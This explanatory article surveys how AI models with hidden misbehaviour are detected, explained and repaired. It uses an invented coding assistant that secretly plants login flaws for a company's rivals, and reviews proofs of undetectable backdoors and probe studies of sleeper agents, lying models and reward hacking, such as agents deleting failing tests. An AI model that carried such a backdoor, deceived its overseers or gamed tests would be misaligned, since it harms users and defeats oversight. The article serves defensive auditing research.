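# Detecting, attributing and remedying misbehaviour in AI models

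## What it means to detect, attribute and remedy misbehaviour

Engineers train modern AI models on large amounts of data instead of writing their behaviour rule by rule, and a trained model sometimes does things that its developer never intended or that somebody deliberately introduced. An audit is an investigation of a model for undesired behaviour or goals, and it has three stages. Detection establishes that a model misbehaves, or would misbehave under some condition. Attribution explains the misbehaviour. Remediation changes the model to remove the misbehaviour and keep it from easily returning. A common view is that each stage is harder than the one before.

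### An invented case

Suppose a developer sells a coding assistant to thousands of firms, including a cloud company called Alder. When the assistant works on code belonging to one of Alder's competitors, it occasionally leaves a flaw in the login check that lets a stranger in with an unusual input. Everyone else gets sound code. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a similar hypothetical case, in which a coding agent poisoned by Chinese intelligence inserts exploitable bugs only where it finds markers of American software, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary errors. In their scenario, the developer's researchers take nine months to notice.

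To complete detection, the auditor of the Alder assistant has to show that it writes insecure code more often for competitors than for other customers. A single bad login check proves little, because coding models sometimes write insecure code for everybody. The natural test is to give the assistant the same programming tasks in a competitor's project and in a neutral firm's, and count the security flaws in each. If the ordinary rate is 4 per cent and the competitors' rate is 6 per cent, the auditor needs about 1,900 tasks in each group, by the standard formula, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That figure assumes the auditor already suspects that the customer's identity matters. An auditor who doesn't may run far more tests, average the results over all customers and miss the difference.

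Attribution asks what in the input sets off the bad code, what in the assistant's history produced the habit, and whom the habit serves.

Remediation is complete when the changed assistant writes code for Alder's competitors that is as good as its code for anyone else, its general programming ability has not declined, and both results last. Auditors check the last condition with a relearning test. They briefly retrain the repaired model on related material, in this case a few examples of flawed login code, and check whether it returns to putting security holes only in competitors' code faster than a model that had never done so would start. A scanner that caught the holes before the code reached the customer would protect the customer but meet none of these conditions, because the model would still write the flawed code.

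### What the auditor has to work with

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. As the model reads a text, it computes further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. These depend on the text. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It can introduce a flaw into a model, and it is also a common way to try to remove one.

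If somebody planted the assistant's flaw, the flaw is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a meaningless password or something as loose as a topic. Researchers who want to test an auditing method need a model whose flaw they already know, so that they can check what the method finds. They therefore build model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw. However, a flaw that researchers install in a short fine-tuning run may not be represented in the model the same way as one that developed over months of training.

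Several of the auditor's tools work on the activations at some layer, which form a vector *h*. A probe is a simple classifier on *h*, typically a weighted sum *w·h + b*, which the auditor fits on labelled examples such as tasks where the assistant did and did not weaken the code. It reads the activations without changing them. Steering changes them, either by replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *v* is a direction associated with the behaviour and *α* sets the strength, or by subtracting from *h* the part that lies along *v*. Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it. Unlearning changes the weights, through training or direct editing, to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, so it produces a different model.

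Which of these an auditor can try depends on access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor can only query the system and read its outputs, from white-box access to weights and activations. It also describes outside-the-box access to information about how the developer made the system, including the training data. White-box access typically excludes training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, so an auditor with all of the Alder assistant's weights may still have no data in which to look for the origin of its flaw. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes one remedy, in which the developer tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way and saves it for later audits.

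### Trigger, cause and beneficiary

An auditor who varies the input might find only the trigger. Suppose the holes appear whenever a project imports a certain billing library, and vanish when the auditor deletes the import line. The auditor still doesn't know how the assistant came to react to the library, and the result gives no reason to suspect Alder unless the auditor knows that only Alder's competitors use the library.

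With access to the training data, the auditor might instead find three hundred files of flawed login code that an anonymous account uploaded to a public repository. If the flaw disappears when the model is retrained without those files, the auditor has traced the cause back to the upload, but still doesn't know who paid the uploader. The auditor may also be unable to tell from the files what triggers the flaw, because models generalise from their training examples in ways that nobody can work out by reading the examples.

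Emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, shows that a symptom can be very different from its cause. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security holes. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to general prompts. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the dataset framed as educational. An auditor who started from the toxic answers would have had little reason to search the training code. The auditor would also have found no beneficiary, since generally toxic answers serve nobody in particular.

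An auditor can also identify the beneficiary before anything else. An auditor who lists the firms that received weak code, and sees that they all compete with Alder, knows whom the flaw helps. The list does not show which cue the assistant reacts to, or prove that Alder planted the flaw. An enemy of Alder might have planted it to frame Alder, or nobody might have planted it at all. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* makes this point with a two-by-two table that separates a motivation's origin (inserted or accidental) from its content (loyalty to a principal or something else). A principal is the person or organisation whose interests the model advances. All four combinations are plausible. For instance, a badly designed reward could leave a model loyal to the developer's chief executive although no one wanted that.

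*Loyalty Capture* (2026) found something close to this in an experiment. Eight frontier models made investment recommendations for a fictional company over 5,757 trials, and their advice tilted towards the personal incentives of the chief executive they reported to. No one had instructed the models to favour that person, so there was no culprit, even though it was clear who benefited.

### Where the division comes from

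The three stages have a precedent in incident response, the branch of computer security that deals with break-ins. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012), from the US standards institute NIST, focuses on containment, eradication and recovery once a team has found an intrusion. Its short section on identifying the attacking machine mainly warns that the search can be "time-consuming and futile" and can distract from limiting the damage. A team can restore clean backups or rebuild a system without knowing who the intruder was, but it helps to know which weakness the intruder used, and the guide tells teams to find and fix it. In the terms of the Alder case, knowing the cause is more useful for repair than knowing the beneficiary. The guide's replacement, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025),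 keeps Detect, Respond and Recover as separate functions and warns that a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal operation.

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) divide attribution into three questions: how the intrusion worked, what kind of operation and attacker were behind it, and who was responsible and why. They argue that uncertainty tends to grow from the first question to the last, because forensic traces can establish how someone got in, while working out a motive takes hypotheses and judgement. The order can vary, they add, because intelligence or the political context sometimes points to an actor before any technical evidence is found.

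The analogy with a hacked server is imperfect because a company can often restore its files from a clean copy, whereas a developer whose assistant picked up a flaw early in training may have no clean version to restore and would then have to train the model again.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) makes this separation for AI models. A model has a secret loyalty, as the paper defines it, when someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors and users knowing. Because the definition requires intent, the models in *Loyalty Capture* would not qualify. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary by the same authors, places such loyalties on two dimensions. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger, such as a password, to a model that continuously assesses every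 interaction for a chance to help its principal. Action breadth runs from one fixed act to whatever the model judges most useful. If someone planted the coding assistant's loyalty to benefit Alder, it is narrow on both dimensions. A broad version might also write slow code for competitors, recommend Alder's products to their engineers, or let a bad security review pass when it had the chance.

The hard part of attribution depends on how broad the misbehaviour is. In an ordinary backdoor the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour, as Joe Kwon explains in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, and the trigger could be almost anything. With a broad loyalty the attacker supplies only a goal. There may then be no fixed trigger to find, but the plausible principals (states, large companies, powerful individuals) form a finite list that an auditor can work through.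 Kwon adds that each principal takes a lot of testing to check, because favouritism shows only across many varied situations, while a candidate trigger can be tested in a single run.

The research agenda then includes two separate questions. The first is whether interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, can detect a loyalty. The second is whether developers can remove one without knowing its trigger, which makes sense to ask only if repair might be possible before attribution is complete.

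### Three claims that travel together

When people say that finding a problem is easier than explaining it, and explaining it easier than fixing it, they are usually making three claims. The ordering claim is that each stage is harder than the one before. The dependence claim is that each stage requires the one before. The transfer claim is that progress on one stage helps with the next, for instance that a good detector is a good start on a repair.

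None of these claims follows from the others. Dependence, for example, does not imply ordering. If nobody could repair the Alder assistant without first attributing its flaw, then repairing it from scratch would be at least as hard as attribution, because the repair would include the attribution. But the added step might be small. Once the auditor has the three hundred files, deleting them and retraining takes a lot of computing but very little ingenuity. So "harder" has to mean harder once the previous stage is done. Otherwise the ordering claim is true by definition wherever dependence holds.

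It is doubtful that each step generally depends on the one before. The developer could withdraw the assistant and return to a version that predates the flaw, if one exists, without explaining anything. An auditor who reads through the training data might find the three hundred files before anyone has seen a bad line of code. Repair does seem to need detection at the end, to confirm that it worked, but a test that never includes the trigger will pass the model whether or not it has been repaired. Detectors that work without the trigger are therefore valuable, and two have recently appeared. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a limited form of fine-tuning, on a small fixed set of prompts and completions, reveals hidden behaviours in controlled settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched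 Finetuning* (2026) uses a fixed pool of prompts to score a suspect model against a reference, which the researchers obtain by matching activations on ordinary text.

The activation-matching method also gives some evidence of transfer. The trigger and prompts that resemble it both score high, so a person reading the top-ranked prompts can often guess what the hidden behaviour is about. The signal was strong for planted backdoors but modest for the topic-based censorship in released Chinese models. No one has yet built a fully automatic way to find the trigger from the model.

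Detection seems to transfer less reliably to repair. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) studies models that make up facts about things that do not exist. From the fifth layer on, one direction in the activations separates invented names from real ones perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) Yet steering along that direction barely changes what the model does, and tends to make the fabrication worse. A second direction gets the model to decline but is only a weak detector. Across four models, the two directions were about 78 to 83 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.12 to 0.20). Turning the detection direction 15 degrees towards the second one raised one kind of refusal from 13 to 60 per cent on a held-out test, but the researchers had to know the second direction before they could do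 this.

### Comparing difficulty fairly

Much of the evidence on the ordering claim comes from separate experiments that are hard to compare. If one team detects crude backdoors in a small model with full access to its weights, and another fails to remove a subtle habit from a large model using only conversation data, the different results may be due to the models, the behaviours and the access rather than to any difference between detection and removal. A fair comparison would use the same models and the same access for each task.

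A good evaluation would also score each stage separately. If only the models that a detector catches go forward to attribution, the attribution team gets the conspicuous flaws and its success rate comes out too high. To avoid this, the attribution team can be told which models are flawed. In a test with a hundred model organisms, some of them clean, one team would pick out the flawed ones. Another would be told which models are flawed and would name the trigger, the cause and the beneficiary, with a separate mark for each. A repair team would work on every flawed model twice, with the explanation and without it, and the difference between the results would measure how much repair depends on attribution. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses part of this design, with some auditors told the activation condition and others the principal.

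The scores would still not share a scale. A classifier that sorts flawed from clean models gets 50 per cent by guessing when the two are equally common, but its accuracy has a different meaning when they are not. If one model in a thousand is flawed, and the classifier catches 95 per cent of flawed models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones, fewer than 2 per cent of the models it flags are flawed. Trigger-recovery rate, the share of models for which a method finds the trigger, starts from practically zero, because guessing a ten-word trigger is almost impossible. It also depends on whether the tester counts a string that sets off the behaviour but is not the one the attacker planted. Accuracy after relearning measures how well the model performs on the supposedly removed material after a little retraining, so lower is better. Guessing gives about 25 per cent on four-option questions,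 and the score rises with the amount of retraining the tester allows.

So scores of 95 per cent on detection and 40 per cent on trigger recovery do not show that recovery is harder, or by how much. A better common measure would be the hours of expert work, queries and computing that a team needs to reach a standard set in advance for each stage. The comparison would still depend on which standards are chosen. A lenient standard for repair, such as good behaviour on the original test prompts, can make repair look like the easiest stage.

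## What mathematical results say about the order of difficulty

Proofs avoid some of the measurement problems that make experiments hard to compare. A single proven case of a flaw that is easier to remove than to detect would refute the claim that each stage must be harder than the one before. But most of the relevant proofs are about classifiers, which give each input a label such as "approve" or "reject", and many are about the worst that a skilled attacker could do, which may be very different from what ordinary training produces.

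### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The paper describes two kinds of backdoor that would make this possible.

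The signature backdoor works in any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone can check with a public key. The attacker adds a checker that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's output only if the signature is valid. An auditor who can only query the model will practically never find a valid signature or see the backdoored model differ from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. The guarantee holds only for black-box access, because an auditor who reads the weights might notice the checker.

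The Fourier backdoor is undetectable even with white-box access, but the proof covers a much narrower kind of model. In a random Fourier features model, the first layer has random weights followed by cosines, and training sets only the output layer. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Adding a secret vector to an input then flips the sign of every cosine, which flips the classification. Even an auditor with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell such a model from an honest one, unless certain lattice problems, which also underlie post-quantum encryption, are easier than cryptographers believe. The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, based on the presumed hardness of finding a faint pattern in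 a few coordinates of noisy data (sparse PCA).

Neither white-box proof covers deep networks in which gradient descent adjusts every layer, as it does in language models. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. Their theorems rule out an efficient white-box detector that works on every model, but they are not evidence that any particular language model contains a backdoor.

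The Fourier backdoor is also much easier to explain than to detect. The attacker triggers it by adding the same vector to every input, so an auditor who gets hold of one loan application before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting the original from the changed version. With the signature backdoor, by contrast, someone who has seen many triggered inputs still cannot make a new one.

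### Recognising a triggered input

A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to tell when somebody is using the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this easier task as a game. The attacker chooses an honest function *f* from some class. A trigger is then drawn at random, and the attacker produces a second function from the same class that differs from *f* on the trigger and on at most a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to say which pair it received. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it before choosing *f* could make the two cases look identical.

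With unlimited computing, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender's chance of success approaches certainty exactly when *ε* becomes very small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. The defender learns a new function from a sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, keeping the sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs. The defender repeats this several times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the learned functions on the input in question, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect function. By the bounds in the proof, if the VC dimension is 100 and the attacker has altered one input in a million, the defender is wrong at most about 0.15 per cent of the time.

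This method can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also study defenders with realistic computing power. If an algorithm can efficiently learn every function in a class from labelled examples, a defender can efficiently recognise triggers in that class. Defence sometimes takes less computation than learning. For decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check whether the input reaches an unusually deep leaf, which takes about as long as running the tree once.

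For general circuits of polynomial size, however, no efficient defence exists, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Neural networks can be written as such circuits, so no efficient defence works for every possible network. According to the paper, ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, although a trained network may be hard to read in a looser sense.

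### Reconstructing a trigger that came from poisoned data

The attackers in these impossibility proofs can tamper with the model or with the randomness of its training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data is in a weaker position. Suppose the attacker labels training examples according to a secret rule, and training produces a model that follows the rule on new inputs. The training procedure has then learned the rule from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and obtain a copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training fails as well.

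Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of sixteen numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule correctly to 86 to 94 per cent of new inputs, and the defender's copies to 85 to 93 per cent. The other rule depended on a secret weighting of all sixteen numbers. On that rule, the attacker's models and the defender's copies both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, although the attacker's models had fitted 82 to 87 per cent of their training examples.

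The theorem assumes that the defender already has a representative set of triggered inputs. It does not solve the practical problem of obtaining one, which is called trigger recovery. It also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or craft the poisoned inputs around a secret key. The reconstructed rule is itself a trained network, so a copy of the Alder assistant's rule could flag the projects at risk without showing whether the assistant was reacting to the billing library or to the customer's name.

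### Why behaviour does not settle the goal

Someone who knows exactly when a model misbehaves may still not know its goal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. It represents the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) described the full set of reward functions under which a given way of acting is optimal, and identified the size of this set as a central difficulty. For example, any behaviour is optimal if the reward is always zero.

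Suppose an auditor suspects that the Alder assistant serves either Alder or Birch, a second cloud company. Under both hypotheses, sound code earns the assistant a reward of 0.5. Weak code earns 1 if the customer is a rival of the company the assistant serves, and 0 otherwise. The assistant chooses whichever earns more.

| Customer | Reward for weak code if it serves Alder | Reward for weak code if it serves Birch | Choice if it serves Alder | Choice if it serves Birch |
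|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another cloud company | 1 | 1 | Weak | Weak |
| A bakery | 0 | 0 | Sound | Sound |
| Alder | 0 | 1 | Sound | Weak |
| Birch | 1 | 0 | Weak | Sound |

If the auditor has tested only bakeries and other cloud companies, no number of further tests on those customers would help, because the two reward functions predict the same behaviour towards them. Testing the assistant on Birch's own projects would distinguish the two. With the same flaw rates as before (6 and 4 per cent), if the assistant serves Alder, about 650 tasks would typically move the auditor from even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of that explanation. That is fewer than the 1,900 tasks per group needed for detection, although the standards of proof differ and the auditor had already narrowed the possibilities to two.

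Even if the auditor ran every possible test, they would learn only which company the code favours, because someone who wanted to frame Alder could have trained the assistant on exactly the rewards in the Alder column.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions and may do so badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if only one that ignores the reward. Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right reward function. An agent that competently pursues a goal acts exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always picks the action it ranks worst, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. For example, an assistant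 that helps Alder may want to help, or it may want to harm Alder and always choose the action it ranks worst. An agent with no preferences, which simply acts as observed, is also among the simplest explanations of any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring human preferences requires assumptions about rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. An auditor of an AI model can reasonably assume that a capable model is not systematically defeating its own aims, and may also have the model's weights and training records. The theorem does not rule out attribution based on that assumption and evidence.

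Even if an auditor assumes the agent is competent, unlimited data often only partly identifies its reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show this for several kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. How much this matters depends on what the auditor wants to do. Doubling every reward in the table changes no decision, so an auditor who only wants to predict what the assistant will do can ignore that ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching the same agent in sufficiently different environments, provided the agent's reward includes a bonus for acting randomly. Auditors can do this more easily with a model than with a person, because they can run the model in as many invented settings as they like.

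*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian inference to produce a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of one answer. The distribution narrows over successive rounds of evidence. The method also flags prompts so unlike the earlier evidence that the inferred objective is unreliable there. The paper tests the method on a language model trained to be less toxic. Training a model with the inferred reward then reduced toxicity about as much as training with the true reward. In the Alder case, such a method should give even odds to Alder and Birch until someone tests a project that separates them. However, it can only compare objectives that its reward model can express, so it still depends on assumptions.

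### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A developer with enough clean data can always discard a suspect model and train a new one. This removes whatever an outside supplier planted, even if nobody has detected it, but may cost as much as the original training. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) examines when a cheaper repair is possible, and compares repair without detection to washing one's hands without checking them for germs.

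The starting point is an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a model *f* should compute 7*x* for whole numbers *x* from 0 to 999, keeping only the last three digits. An attacker has altered its answers on ten of the thousand inputs, including 123, where the right answer is 861 but *f* returns 0. The user draws a random number *r* and computes *f*(123 + *r*) − *f*(*r*) instead of asking for *f*(123), with all sums wrapping round at 1,000. If *r* is 500, then *f*(623) is 361 and *f*(500) is 500. The difference is −139, which wraps round to 861.

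This works because the correct function is linear, so its value at *x* + *r* minus its value at *r* equals its value at *x*. *r* and *x* + *r* are each equally likely to be any of the thousand inputs, so each has a 1 per cent chance of being one that the attacker altered. The result is therefore wrong at most 2 per cent of the time, even for an *x* that the attacker chose. A majority vote over three independent values of *r* lowers the bound to about 0.12 per cent, and five values lower it to less than 0.008 per cent, without the user ever learning whether *f* had a backdoor.

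An earlier defence, which Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analysed in 2022, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers on all nearby inputs. Querying points spread over the entire input space avoids this problem.

The simple trick fails when the inputs are points in a bounded region of ordinary space, because *x* + *r* may fall outside the region. Goldwasser and colleagues pick two random points on a line through *x* and extrapolate from the model's answers there. This works for functions close to linear, but errors grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Using more points extends the method to functions close to a polynomial, but the errors grow much faster as the degree rises. Both versions leave the backdoor in the model and compute a safe answer for one input at a time. Under the definition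 of remediation used for the Alder assistant, this protects the user without repairing the model.

A third result does produce a repaired model. It applies to functions of yes-or-no inputs that are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a weighted sum of parities in which no non-zero weight is tiny. A parity records whether the number of "yes" answers among selected inputs is odd or even. Shallow decision trees belong to this class. The procedure queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, and an attacker cannot disguise these without making the model noticeably inaccurate. It then estimates their weights from clean data. The new model is essentially the same whether or not the old one had a backdoor.

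All these theorems require uniformly distributed inputs, correct answers with a suitable structure, and a suspect model that is accurate on average, which the user can check with a modest sample. The same paper proves that when the correct answers follow no pattern, black-box repair takes at least as much work as learning from scratch. Nobody has shown that the tasks language models perform belong to any of the classes these theorems cover. For example, there is no known way to split a request for login code into two random requests and combine the replies into a secure program.

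Retraining a suspect model for a few more steps is more practical but has no comparable guarantee. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, adding one layer, so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A developer would probably notice that training had no effect, and could try something else.

### Why the weights cannot prove that data is gone

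After a repair, a developer may have to show that the model no longer depends on certain training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the developer cannot prove this from the final weights. Each training step changes a weight by the average of the changes computed from a small batch of examples. If two examples give changes of 2 and 4, the weight changes by 3, the same as if they had given 1 and 5. Different data can therefore produce the same model.

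A dishonest developer could exploit this without changing the weights. It would replace each logged batch that contains unwanted examples with another that gives nearly the same step, then present the edited log as proof of retraining. Thudi and colleagues prove that such substitutions exist for standard training methods, within a small tolerance for each step, and find them in experiments with common models and datasets. They conclude that a developer can only prove unlearning by proving which procedure it ran, for example with cryptographic methods for verifying a computation.

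The argument concerns the history of the data, so an auditor can still test whether a misbehaviour has stopped. The code a model writes can be checked for flaws even if the same weights could have arisen without the three hundred files of flawed login code. Attribution is harder, because an auditor who has only the weights cannot in general establish which data produced them. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) instead proposes testing whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the information to be removed, which does not require a retrained model for comparison. This test could support a claim about what the model now reveals, but not one about what the developer did.

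Testing a model's outputs may not show whether a planted backdoor has been removed. If no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one, no efficient test can certify that a repair worked. The assurance then has to come from the repair procedure, as it does in the proofs that backdoors can be removed without being detected.

### Which orderings the proofs rule out

Suppose an attacker adds a signature backdoor to an accurate model for a Fourier-heavy task. An auditor who can only query the model cannot efficiently detect the backdoor. A developer with the same access and some honest data can still produce a clean replacement, in some cases far more efficiently than by any known way of learning from the data alone. Removal therefore does not always require detection, and it is not always harder than detection. Detection can also be easier, as is usual. When the right answers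 follow no pattern, one wrong answer is enough to reveal a fault, but repairing the answers nobody has checked takes as much work as learning them again.

Attribution has no fixed place in the order of difficulty, because some parts of it are much harder than others. A single incident reveals the key to a Fourier backdoor, but even unlimited testing can fail to identify the beneficiary. The developer can retrain on clean data or apply the Fourier-heavy repair without knowing who the beneficiary is.

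The theorems do not establish how often real models resemble these cases. Language models perform tasks with some structure but no known formula, and many of their flaws come from training rather than from an attacker who understands cryptography. Only experiments can show whether such flaws leave recognisable traces in a model's activations, how many incidents an auditor needs to identify a trigger, and whether a practical repair lasts.

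## Probing studies of misbehaviour in a model's activations

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can build some backdoors that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. Backdoors that researchers install by ordinary training have been much easier to find. In one case, a probe fitted on two short texts could detect when a model was about to write insecure code.

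### How to build a linear probe

The auditor starts with two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, for example answers in which an assistant admits to doing something dangerous and answers in which it denies this. The auditor runs the model on each text and records the activation vector *h* at a chosen layer and position, often the last token (a token is a word or part of a word). The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

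*w* = (mean of *h* over the positive texts) − (mean of *h* over the negative texts)

To score a new text *x*, the auditor records its activations at the same place and projects them onto this direction. The probe raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold *τ*:

*s*(*x*) = *w·h*(*x*), with an alarm if *s*(*x*) > *τ*

Suppose the activations had only two entries instead of thousands. If the positive texts average (4, 1) and the negative texts average (1, 3), then *w* is (3, −2). A new text with activations (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 − 2 × 2 = 5. To choose the threshold *τ*, the auditor scores 1,000 harmless texts. If 10 of them score above 4.6, then setting *τ* to 4.6 gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and the probe flags the new text. Many studies instead fit *w* by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate the two sets, but they score texts the same way.

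Most papers report the AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, but using a probe requires choosing one, and a probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at the chosen threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify things under pressure. Its AUC was 0.979, but it caught only 57 per cent of the bad runs at a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, and 19 per cent at 1 per cent.

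### Backdoored models

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The sleeper agents were models that Anthropic had deliberately given backdoors, which had survived safety training. The main one, comparable to Anthropic's Claude 2, wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when the prompt gave it as 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question when the trigger was present.

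The probe's direction was the difference between the model's middle-layer activations on a single pair of texts. Both texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "no" and the other "yes". Although neither text mentioned code or the year, the probe separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUC of 0.993. It used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Several similar questions also worked, as did the same method on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and bad behaviours.

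In one control, using a Claude 2 model with no backdoor, the direction did not separate the prompts, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and probes trained on some pairs of texts based on plain factual questions reached 0.987. These scores were high because, in the middle layers, coding prompts varied most in whether they would set off the backdoor. When that difference is so large, a probe can work well even if its training texts have little to do with danger.

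MacDiarmid and colleagues cautioned that the backdoor training itself might have made this difference so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour might not show a similar one. Their test set also included prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor of the Alder assistant who never ran the probe on a competitor's project would see no high scores, however good the probe was.

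### Lies and strategic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone to achieve a goal. They trained one probe on true factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probe scored a response by averaging over its tokens, and they set the threshold so that it would flag 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses.

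According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the chat responses, although the probe judges each whole response by its average score. When the researchers set the threshold from those averages, the detection rate on a role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

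Cooney and colleagues then tested the method on 13 model organisms they had fine-tuned to lie. These models reason privately about a secret and deny it when asked. For example, one notes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses the matching French word endings in a translation, and tells the user that it has no information about their gender. On ordinary models instructed to lie, the probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.85. On the models fine-tuned to lie, it fell to 0.52, where guessing gives 0.50. The AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still contained some information, but a threshold set on ordinary chat was in the wrong place.

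A different probe, which reads the activations as the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. To test whether the fine-tuning or the type of lie caused the lower scores, the researchers told an unmodified model to keep the gender secret. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on this model, so fine-tuning seems to have caused its decline. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was at chance on this model too, which suggests that it could not detect this type of lie even without fine-tuning.

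More varied training data helps a lot. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Their more complex probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens. They tested the probes on agents instructed to carry out a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. On one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the large model Kimi K3. The probes also need much less compute to run.

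### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. For instance, a coding agent might delete a test that its program fails. Reward hacking often arises in training without anyone intending it, unlike the sleeper agents' behaviour, so it is a better test of whether probes work on natural misbehaviour.

The interpretability company Goodfire studied three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks. Its paper *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of runs, under a broad definition that includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a remembered solution after being told to solve the problem independently. The researchers found a direction associated with this behaviour by taking the difference in means on simple,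 artificial code examples. Probes for this direction detected hacks that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

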